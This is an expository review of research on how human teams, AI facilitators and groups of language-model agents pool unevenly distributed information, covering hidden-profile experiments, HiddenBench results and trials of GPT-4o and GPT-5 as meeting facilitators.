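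People build this knowledge about one another from job titles, shared experience and seeing who turns out to be right. These clues work poorly for a chatbot. The same program under the same name might have a patient's complete record one day and two typed lines the next, and both versions of Alex looked alike to the people using them. A chatbot's training also lets it talk fluently about collapsed lungs whether or not it has seen this patient's scan. Bienefeld and colleagues add that many AI systems find patterns in data without preset rules, so their users can't easily tell what an output is based on.

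Shaikh and Eppich recommend that medical simulations begin with a briefing on the AI's role, scope and known limitations. A sentence such as "Alex has seen only 24 of the 40 attributes" might have changed how the teams in the pilot experiment used the AI, though that needs testing. People seem to want an AI that shares information that keeps the team aware of its situation or adds to its memory. In *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about imaginary teams and found that attitudes depended most on whether the AI shared such information. The survey measured only opinions, so it doesn't show that sharing this information improves decisions.

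Unlike the students, the intensive care staff studied by Bienefeld and colleagues already knew the system they were working with, including what it measured and where to find the readings. All 180 had used the adaptive ventilator for at least six months, and for almost three years on average.

The researchers used sequence analysis to find that doubts often followed a look at the ventilator in the better teams. This method compares what people do immediately after a given action with what chance would predict. The researchers also tracked new ideas about the diagnosis and what happened right after someone asked a colleague for information. They split the teams at the median performance score into 22 better and 23 weaker ones. In the table, scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant, and a negative score means the second event followed the first less often than chance would predict.

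| What came next | After the ventilator, better teams | After the ventilator, weaker teams | After a colleague, better teams | After a colleague, weaker teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new idea about the diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Someone voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Consulting the ventilator led directly to a new idea or an objection more often in the better teams than in the weaker ones. The better teams consulted it 16.5 times per 20 minutes and the weaker teams 19.1 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

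This fits the distinction between facts and recommendations. The ventilator showed readings that anyone could confirm on the screen, and the team had to make the diagnosis. But Bienefeld and colleagues see a risk in using a machine's readings to speak up. If people get used to objecting only when a machine's readings support them, they may not voice equally valid doubts that lack such support.

The negative scores for colleagues probably don't show that asking people for information is harmful, because the method considers only the next event the observer labeled. One question to a colleague often leads to another, and this alone would make new ideas and doubts appear less often right after a question, even if the answers helped the team a minute later.

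The rest of the evidence has limits beyond being observational. Splitting teams at the median can put two teams with nearly identical scores in opposite groups. The gap between 3.01 and 1.55 is also small enough to be chance, though the gap for voicing doubts is harder to dismiss. Each team faced only one of three emergencies, and the ventilator presumably provides more information about a collapsed lung than about a heart attack, so some of the pattern could come from the cases. A ventilator also differs from a language model in that it doesn't argue or offer opinions, and people know what its information is about.

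### Facts that the AI volunteers

The ventilator and Alex both provided information only when someone consulted them, which leaves it to people to ask, and some don't. In each of the two groups that had Alex, six of the 28 teams never received its full list. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* treats drawing out facts as part of a leader's job, along with managing time and combining what the team knows. It uses parallel puzzles so that the same leader can take the test with AI teammates and with human ones.

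An AI could also bring up its facts unasked. Gurkan and Yan (2023), in *Chatbot Catalysts*, studied whether the timing matters. They put 188 people into 47 teams of four, which met on Zoom and advised a company on energy drinks. The teams had 15 minutes to rank five new products by likely profit. Each member had 14 of the 25 pieces of information.

A chatbot joined every team and posted three facts in the chat, two minutes apart. It began at the start of the discussion in about half of the teams and halfway through in the others. An experimenter secretly operated it so that every team got the same messages. The teams knew that the chatbot would only share information, so they had no recommendation to follow and no reason to wonder about its role.

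Teams that got the facts early scored 8.16 out of 12 on average, and teams that got them late scored 6.57 (p = 0.03). A random ranking would average 4, and swapping two neighboring products lowers the score by two points, so the difference between the teams is slightly smaller than the effect of one swap. The early teams also made more use of the information they had. Raters gave each fact up to five points depending on whether anyone acknowledged it, asked about it or combined it with another fact, and the early teams totaled 59.2 points, compared with 47.7 for the late teams.

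Each of the three facts was already known to at least one team member. When the chatbot posted them, everyone learned them, and whoever already had a fact could confirm it. This may have made the facts more credible than unshared facts usually are. Gurkan and Yan propose a broader effect, in which the chatbot's example encourages people to share their own information before time pressure sets in. In their data, teams with the early chatbot discussed the facts more thoroughly only in the first half of the meeting.

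The experiment had no teams without a chatbot, so the early messages may have helped, or the late ones may have interrupted people who were trying to finish. The early teams also had the three facts for twice as long. Still, the result is what one would expect if premature commitment makes late facts harder to use.

A real AI system would have to decide for itself when to contribute. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested how well current models do this. They had 89 people hold 35 typed group conversations, either planning trips and events or discussing research. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could have usefully contributed. For each message, they marked the best point in the conversation to send it and the range of acceptable points.

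The researchers gave these messages to 15 models and asked them when to post each one. In the realistic version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to speak. In the other version, it saw the whole conversation before deciding.

| | Matched a participant's best moment | Fell within a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
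| Outsiders deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the models decided live, 46.4% of their messages came too early for every participant and only 1.0% came too late for all of them. Where their written reasoning was available, the models almost always justified speaking by saying that the message was relevant, and they considered waiting for a better moment in 0.14% of cases. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched a best moment 32.8% of the time. Deciding live is hard for people too, as the outsiders, who had not taken part in the conversations, did only slightly better than the average model, and the difference could be chance.

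This doesn't necessarily conflict with the energy drink experiment, where early was better. Wang and colleagues measured when people would have welcomed a message, while Gurkan and Yan measured how good the decision was. The energy drink teams also knew their five options from the beginning, so any fact about them was relevant at once, whereas in an open conversation about a trip, hotel prices are a distraction until somebody mentions hotels.

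So for a team choosing among known options, speaking too early is probably less harmful than speaking too late. An early message takes up some attention, while a fact that comes too late may not affect the decision at all. People's sense of good timing may also mislead them here, since a message that disturbs an emerging agreement can be right even if it is unwelcome. The participants in the chat study judged each message in hindsight and never saw how it would have changed the conversation, so their answers can't show whether better timing would have led to better plans.

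An AI that holds some of the facts can also ask for the rest. Wu, Pappu and colleagues tested this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), placing each model in a small team with other language models and a scripted teammate. In one set of tasks, the scripted teammate played a member who had the deciding fact but didn't realize that it mattered. The five leading models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, passed 88% of these tests on average. Seven open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, averaged 30%. The results include only tasks that a model could solve alone when it had all the facts, so the failures were not due to the difficulty of the questions.

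The leading models did much worse, passing only 45% of the tests, when the teammate with the key fact became upset and withdrew from the conversation. When models failed at either kind of task, they usually gave no sign of noticing the problem.

Models were also less likely to act without being asked when they were busy. In a closer study of tasks where the team needed something that was nobody's job, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 together acted in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72% on a busy one. In one task, the model had to schedule operations, and a colleague's list had a patient with a latex allergy in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and had the patient moved, but GPT-6 Astra never opened it. The teams were simulated and included no people, so it's uncertain how the same models would do on a hospital ward, where colleagues interrupt,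 talk over one another and leave the room.

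## Whether language models pool information better than people

In a hidden profile, a language model has some advantages over a person. It can reread its facts each time it writes, whereas the students in the pilot-selection experiment remembered fewer than half of theirs. It also has no reputation to protect by keeping quiet. But an AI member makes the same mistake people usually make if it never asks what its colleagues know or never mentions what only it has read.

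The same failure to pool information can happen inside the AI. An assistant that looks like one system to a clinician may consist of several agents, which are copies of a language model that each have their own instructions and information. One might read the doctors' notes, another the laboratory results and a third the scans, before one of them writes a recommendation. If they don't pool what they found, the clinician gets a single confident answer and can't easily tell that a fact was left out.

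### The HiddenBench tasks

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested groups of agents on 65 hidden-profile tasks that they call HiddenBench. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate during heavy rain. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies through a tunnel, and a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one fact that the others lack:

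- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. In the earlier example with three clinicians, each finding was informative on its own. Here, a leader who knows only that the river is below the bridge may take that as good news and has little reason to share it.

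Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from earlier studies of people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates for the rest, and the researchers kept the 57 that GPT-4.1, answering without discussion, got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. This filter makes it unlikely that groups fail merely because the tasks are too hard.

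The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. A model's score when working alone did not reliably predict the score of a group of its copies.

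### How people did on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted online for 15 minutes and earned money for a correct answer.

| Correct answers on three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but gained less from discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between people's first score and their score with all the facts, but only 31% of the same gap for GPT-4.1. With so few groups, the difference after discussion could be due to chance.

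Other models gave very different results in another test, apparently on the same three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% after discussion, well above people who had every fact from the start, while GPT-5 mini scored zero. These figures seem to come from only about nine groups per model, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. So even among models from 2025, some pooled information better than people and others much worse.

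### Agents leave facts out

Li and colleagues then made every agent include all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that people have more trouble with this step. The comparison is a little unfair to people, though, because in most HiddenBench tasks the pooled facts rule out the wrong options entirely. The human experiments asked people to weigh good points against bad ones, which leaves more room for a first impression to influence the result.

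The researchers' instructions are probably part of the reason the agents did not share more facts. The researchers told each agent to reply in one or two sentences and did not mention that the others had different facts. Under those conditions, an agent tends to name an option and give the obvious reason for it, and the next one agrees. The better models sometimes noticed that a fact was new to them and asked for more.

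GPT-4.1 did worse in larger groups, scoring 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. Some of this drop is expected, because the tasks are supposed to require every private fact. If each fact is shared with probability 0.8, all of them are shared 51% of the time with three agents, 41% with four and 21% with seven. The actual drop was steeper, but the score for seven agents comes from only five tasks.

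### Telling agents to share

A model told that the facts differ from agent to agent still fails quite often. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when the researchers told it about the uneven distribution and 46.7% when they told it to share everything. Both scores are above 23.3% but far below the 73.3% it reached with all the facts.

A fixed procedure raised scores more. In two rounds of exchange, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%.

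Those gains probably overstate what the procedure would do elsewhere. GPT-4.1 averaged about 34% across all 65 tasks in the group-size test, so 3.7% is an unusually low starting point. Each agent also holds only about five facts, one of them private, so two rounds can bring out most of what it has. An agent with a patient's full record would have to choose which of thousands of facts to share.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a separate controller to choose which agent speaks. After each message, the controller estimates how uncertain, divided and repetitive the discussion is. It then picks an agent and a request, such as asking whoever has spoken least for a new fact. With a simple set of rules, the controller raised average accuracy on HiddenBench across 15 models from 28.5% to 84.3%. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion scored 73.1%. When the researchers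 removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed the one that draws in quiet agents.

A much simpler remedy is to ask for evidence before recommendations. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) added different instructions to the first round of discussion on all 65 tasks. The main instruction was: "Before recommending an option, state the concrete observations in the information you received." A separate copy of the same model then read the whole discussion and chose an option.

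| Instruction added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| State evidence first and don't recommend yet | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| State evidence first | 55.9% | 35.9% |
| Don't recommend yet | 40.5% | 22.6% |
| Write a full, careful reply | 38.5% | 31.3% |

For Llama, most of the gain came from asking for evidence. Also forbidding a recommendation added only 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. None of the instructions clearly changed Qwen's results. The experiment doesn't explain why two models of similar size and age reacted so differently, so it is worth testing such an instruction on the model that will be used. The experiment also doesn't show whether people should state evidence first.

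### Scores for newer models

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are small models from 2024. Three studies give HiddenBench scores for models from 2026. Imel and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Babu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B and a Flash model from the DeepSeek V4 series in *BASIS*.

| Model | Discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
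|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Two rounds, step-by-step reasoning off | 24.6% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Fixed speaking order | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fixed speaking order | 43.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Eight rounds | 67.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 series, Flash | Eight rounds | 71.5% | – |

Closely related DeepSeek models score from 24.6% to 71.5%, so the way researchers run the discussion seems to matter at least as much as the model. Private facts have more chances to come up in eight rounds than in two. In the two-round discussions, agents stated their private facts in full only 1.7% of the time, according to a word-matching count that misses paraphrases. A copy of the model that read the whole discussion chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a copy that saw only the task and the options.

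Ruan and colleagues also told agents to consider, before each message, what the others might know, lack or believe. This raised Qwen3.8-27B to 75.3% and the DeepSeek model to 79.2%. So these newer models still fail in a fifth to a quarter of cases, even when reminded in detail that other agents may have different information.

None of these studies tested the strongest current models on HiddenBench. In the closest available evidence, Wu and colleagues found that leading models usually got the deciding fact from a teammate. Those models probably pool facts much better than the 30.1% average suggests. However, getting one fact from one teammate is easier than assembling four facts that nobody knows are important.

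### Finding the facts in long documents

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built harder tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. For each task, they identified a small set of facts that were all needed for the right decision. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when the researchers divided these facts among several agents instead of giving them all to one. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the source documents. In a payroll tax task, for example, one agent had to notice a payment of $5,012 in an excerpt. If it missed the payment, asking it what it knew would not help the other agents.

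The wording of the question also matters. In 59 finance tasks, groups in which a coordinating agent chose which agent spoke and asked it a specific question did worse than groups that took turns. The gap was 17.8 points when each agent had one of the needed facts and 31.4 points when one agent had all but one of them. The agent with most of the facts got a narrow question and often gave only part of what it had. When the researchers replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute", the gap was no longer significantly larger when one agent had most of the facts.

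This seems to favor open questions, but sharing more can also hurt a group's decisions. In 44 tax tasks, some agents had long documents that contained none of the needed facts. Groups succeeded 21.2% of the time with these agents' messages included, and 68.9% of the time when the researchers deleted the messages and had the final decision made again. Members of a team with long records need to select relevant information as well as share it.

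A specific question can help when the asker knows what information is missing. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent an error code and another the manual for handling it. Under a tight limit on message length, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent sent its code before the second replied. When the second agent instead had to send as much of the manual as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. A third model, Gemma, did not send the code in 32 of 50 cases, and so gained nothing from being able to ask.

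### What reaches the final decision

Agents can also lose facts by passing on conclusions instead of evidence. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They can find out whether the connectors match by sharing the types, but not by sharing their estimates. In Chu and Shen's version with several product features, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when the agents passed on the features.

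In long discussions, software often compresses the conversation into a short memory for the agent that makes the decision. Imel and colleagues studied what such a memory should keep. In one of their tasks, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier. One company has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. If the memory includes the inspections but omits the nine-day delay, it could lead the hospital to choose the wrong supplier even though everything in it is true.

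They compared three rules for choosing which facts to keep in a memory that could hold about 60% of the text: those the fewest agents mentioned, those mentioned first, or those relevant to the hospital's criteria. They also varied whether the facts supporting the right option were private and the misleading ones shared, as in a hidden profile, or the reverse.

| Rule | Hidden profile, Qwen / Llama | Reverse, Qwen / Llama |
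|---|---|---|
| Rarest facts first | 97% / 97% | 22% / 18% |
| Earliest facts first | 26% / 31% | 96% / 96% |
| Relevant facts first | 74% / 77% | 67% / 78% |

Favoring rare facts works very well in a hidden profile and very badly in the reverse case. Averaged over all the arrangements tested, it did no better than keeping facts at random. Relevance is a safer rule, but it doesn't separate helpful facts from misleading ones, since the safety inspections are just as relevant as the slow repairs. The results depended on the balance of evidence left in memory for each option.

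The deciding model also gave extra weight to facts that many agents had stated, much as people do through social validation. With every fact in the memory, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 72.8% of the hidden profiles when each fact carried a list of the agents who had mentioned it, and 97.2% without the lists. The researchers had assigned the shared facts to all the agents, so the extra names added no evidence. A summary should therefore note how many people observed something independently, rather than how many mentioned it.

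Agents can reach a correct answer without pooling their facts well. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored both the answer and the shared record the agents left behind. In two comparisons using only reliable facts, dividing the facts among agents lowered the answer score by 7% and 12%, and the record score by 34% both times. If a hospital keeps that record for the next shift, gaps in it could affect decisions nobody had in mind when the agents wrote it.

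## Whether an AI facilitator helps a group pool its facts

Babu and colleagues showed with their controller that managing the discussion works well among language models. People are harder to manage because they can ignore a request, resent being singled out or keep their first choice after hearing every fact. Two large randomized experiments published in 2026 tested whether a language model can facilitate a group of people. Groups in one experiment shared more facts but made no better decisions, while in the other far more groups reached the right answer.

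Research on meetings distinguishes process interventions, such as keeping time, inviting quiet members to speak or summarizing what people have said, from content interventions, in which the facilitator contributes facts, judgments or recommendations. *Meeting Facilitation* (Miranda and Bostrom, 1999) compared the two long before language models could do either. Process interventions made meetings run better, and content interventions made them run worse. The better-run meetings left members more satisfied but did not improve their decisions.

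The line between process and content is not always clear. "Nobody has mentioned the laboratory results" is about process, while "the laboratory results point to diagnosis A" is about content. A summary falls in between, because whoever writes it chooses what to include.

### The city experiment

In the larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Ten facts described each city, and a city's score was the number of good facts minus the number of bad ones.

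| Facts read | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's share | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange's share | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green's, Pink's or Red's share | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron was the best choice, but every member's own facts favored Myloria. All five members read that Eldoron was humid, while five of its seven good points, such as its easy public transportation, were each given to only one member. Members could reread their facts during the ten-minute discussion but could not copy and paste them.

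Some groups had no facilitator. Others saw one message at the start, saying that people might have different information and that they should encourage everyone to share it. In the remaining groups, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o acted as facilitator. Both had the same instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

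| | No facilitator | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, out of 30 | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favored Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups choosing Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only GPT-4o clearly increased the number of facts mentioned. The groups it facilitated did not send more messages, and their most talkative members did not contribute more. The gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so trained ones might do better.

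The differences in correct choices could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each of these conditions, the true effect of GPT-4o compared with no facilitator could be anywhere from a drop of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6.

Failing to mention enough facts was only part of the problem. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have picked Eldoron, but only 23% did. At least 40% of these groups therefore chose another city even though the facts in their own chat favored Eldoron on balance.

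The extra facts also barely changed which city had the better case, since 60% of the groups without a facilitator had mentioned enough to favor Eldoron too. The groups with GPT-4o divided their attention more evenly among the three cities, so some of the additional facts were probably about Cragnio, which almost nobody needed to hear about. Fifteen of the 30 facts were unshared, and only seven of those improved Eldoron's position against Myloria. Getting Pink and Green to speak made participation more equal, but they had no unshared facts, so they could only mention ones that somebody else also had.

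Facts about Myloria were also more strongly tied to the decision than facts about Eldoron. Each additional point for Eldoron among the mentioned facts went with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each additional point for Myloria went with about half the odds. This pattern would be expected if members judged the case mainly by how well their first choice was holding up. However, a group that already leans toward Myloria may also mention more of its good points, so the preference could explain which facts were mentioned instead of resulting from them. If the facts do affect the decision, a facilitator might help more by asking what is wrong with the favorite than by asking for more facts about every option.

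### The faculty-hiring experiment

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three each chose a professor from three candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or citations, rated average, good or exceptional. All members saw the same four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The instructions said the correct candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes.

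| Exceptional ratings seen by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

This is not strictly a hidden profile, because the facts that member 1 starts with already favor A, the right candidate. The task is still quite easy to get wrong, because A leads by a single rating. A group that overlooks one of A's exceptional ratings may see a three-way tie. Members who only add up their private counts would favor C, with seven to A's six and B's five, because the two exceptional ratings of C that everyone saw count three times.

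A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, GPT-5 posted messages that the whole group could read, and in the rest, each member had a private GPT-5 facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. GPT-5 could send three kinds of message:

- a summary of the ratings mentioned so far, listed by candidate;
- a nudge to somebody who had said little or had named no specific attribute;
- a devil's advocate message, which argued for a candidate other than the one the group favored.

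GPT-5 received no ratings until a member mentioned them, but it was told which attributes each member had been given. In the private version, it was told this only about its own user. The public facilitator could therefore direct questions about teaching to the members who had that information, which gave it some of the transactive memory (knowledge of who knows what) that groups usually lack. The devil's advocate messages are content interventions under the usual definition, even though GPT-5 had to build its argument from what people had said.

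A scoring step determined when GPT-5 would speak. The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful each kind of message would be at that moment. In its instructions, 60 to 70 meant a moderate need and 80 to 100 a strong one. GPT-5 was instructed to rate a summary higher when several topics were running in parallel, a nudge higher when someone had been silent for eight to ten lines, and a devil's advocate message higher when everybody agreed quickly. A recent message of the same kind lowered the rating.

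GPT-5 rated each type of message it could send. If the highest rating was above 70, it wrote that type of message in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise, it stayed silent. For example, if all three members quickly settled on option C without objection, GPT-5 might rate a devil's advocate message 85, a summary 55 and a nudge 30, and would then argue for A or B. If somebody posted while GPT-5 was still writing, the software discarded the draft and scored the conversation again.

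Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for A. With one, 56.5% did, and the success rate was the same for the public and private versions (26 of 46 groups each). The difference between facilitated and unfacilitated groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The researchers excluded another 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because a member never cast a final vote.

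### How much of the gain was agreement

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could raise the score by helping members either find the right candidate or agree. Córdova and colleagues report how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote, and the number of unanimous groups in each condition can be inferred from these figures.

| | No facilitator | Private GPT-5 | Public GPT-5 |
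|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for any candidate, of 46 groups | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of unanimous groups that chose A | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| Unshared ratings of A mentioned, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The success rate is the share of groups that were unanimous multiplied by the share of unanimous groups that were right. Without a facilitator, that is 50% × 65%, or about 33%. If GPT-5 had only made more groups unanimous, and 65% of those had still been right, the success rate would have reached 52% with the private version and 54% with the public one. So more agreement accounts for roughly 20 of the 24 percentage points gained.

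The gain still has some value. The facilitated conditions had 11 more right unanimous votes and only three or four more wrong ones, whereas pushing split groups toward agreement at random would have produced many more wrong decisions. But the measure probably overstates the benefit for a committee that decides by majority. Some of the 23 split groups without a facilitator presumably had two votes for A, and a majority rule would have counted them as correct. Some split groups with a facilitator would have counted too, but there were far fewer of those.

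Better pooling explains only a small part of the result. The public facilitator raised the number of unshared ratings of A that groups mentioned from 1.7 to 2.3, and the private one had no clear effect. Córdova and colleagues also checked whether each member's own facts, combined with those mentioned in the chat, showed A ahead. This was true for all three members in 15 of the groups without a facilitator, 12 with the private facilitator and 19 with the public one.

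Much of the improvement came from groups in which at most one member could see that A was ahead. Of these groups, 6 of 28 chose A unanimously without a facilitator, compared with 15 of 33 with the private facilitator and 10 of 23 with the public one. The member who could see A's lead was probably often member 1, who had favored A from the beginning. The other two may have deferred to that person or accepted a vague report such as "A has three exceptionals", which the researchers did not count as mentioning a specific rating. These exploratory comparisons of a small number of groups suggest that GPT-5 helped groups unite behind a member who was already right at least as much as it helped them discover the answer.

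### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in at least nine ways that could matter.

| | City experiment | Faculty-hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' own facts favor | The same wrong city | One the right candidate, two different wrong ones |
| Rule for choosing | None stated | Most exceptional ratings |
| Reward for a correct choice | None | $1.50 each, if unanimous |
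| What counts as correct | Majority of members report the right choice | All three vote for the right choice |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the model spoke | Every 90 seconds, or when asked | When a rating exceeded 70 |
| What the model did | Called on members, tallied pros and cons | Summaries, nudges, devil's advocate |
| Knew who held which kind of fact | No | Yes, fully in the public version |

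Neither experiment varied any of these features, apart from whether GPT-5's messages were public or private, so every explanation of the difference is untested. Several of the features were also the same for groups with and without a facilitator, so they can't by themselves explain why facilitated groups did better. A bonus available to both, for example, could explain it only by making the facilitator more useful, perhaps because people who want to win pay more attention to its summaries.

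The most promising explanation is the members' first preferences, together with how the researchers scored the groups. In the city experiment, members reported the same choice in 254 of the 281 groups, so a facilitator had little room to increase agreement. More agreement would also have united more groups behind Myloria, since no member's own facts favored Eldoron. In the faculty-hiring experiment, half of the unfacilitated groups were split, and one member usually had good reason to prefer the right candidate from the start, so helping people agree could raise the score.

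The student election and pilot-selection studies fit this explanation, because nearly all the partly informed groups that succeeded without an AI included someone who had favored the right candidate from the start. An experiment could test it directly by giving all three members of the hiring groups the same wrong favorite and changing nothing else, which Córdova and colleagues suggest as a next step.

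The stated rule is another plausible explanation. Participants in the faculty-hiring experiment had to pass a comprehension check on the rule, and GPT-5's summaries listed the exceptional ratings that the rule told them to count. A group that read such a summary only had to compare three numbers. GPT-4o's tallies of pros and cons were less decisive because members could still disagree about whether, for example, good nightlife outweighs heavy traffic. Groups also tend to negotiate over opinions more when a task looks like a matter of judgment. This matters in practice because hiring committees rarely agree on a scoring rule beforehand, though they could.

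Group size and the model's age probably matter less, because GPT-4o did get more members to contribute and the groups went wrong afterwards. Three people are easier to draw out than five, and each has a larger share of the facts, but GPT-4o was already good enough at getting people to share. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, and a newer model might write better summaries.

How and when the models intervened could matter more. GPT-4o's instructions did not tell it to challenge a group that agreed too early. GPT-5 sent a devil's advocate message to 56% of participants in the private version and 76% in the public one, but almost every participant with a facilitator also received a summary, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of message. GPT-4o's messages were also much longer than the human facilitators', averaging 79 words compared with nine, and participants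 found it more distracting. It sent about seven messages in ten minutes, so participants had some 550 words to read while trying to chat.

A facilitator can evidently speak less without doing worse. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, let a language model write and revise its own rules for when to speak, using records of 432 earlier conversations. The resulting facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns than ones that followed instructions written by the researchers, and participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction. The tasks were an open discussion, a negotiation and the choice of a charity, none of which had a correct answer.

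### Private or public messages

Groups made correct decisions equally often whether GPT-5 sent its messages publicly or privately, but people liked the public messages better. They rated the public facilitator higher on all eight survey items, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

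An older experiment seems to point the other way. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, used a simple chatbot without a language model in 42 groups writing an advertising slogan. Every six minutes, the chatbot identified the member who had contributed least. In some groups, it named that person in front of everyone. In others, it contacted them privately, addressed the whole group, or asked a talkative member to bring them in.

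The researchers measured how evenly members contributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything. It was 0.19 when the chatbot named the quiet member publicly, 0.11 when it messaged that member privately, and 0.10 when it sent a public message to everybody. People also found private messages less embarrassing. None of the approaches improved the slogans. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven groups.

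The two findings are compatible if people mind a public reprimand but not a public summary. Do and colleagues mostly tested messages saying that somebody had written too little. GPT-5's public messages included both such nudges and summaries, which are more useful if everyone sees the same one. The city experiment also fits this explanation. GPT-4o named people in public, and one participant wrote that "it reminded me to start sharing more", but another felt singled out. A sensible design would post summaries to the group and send nudges privately, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

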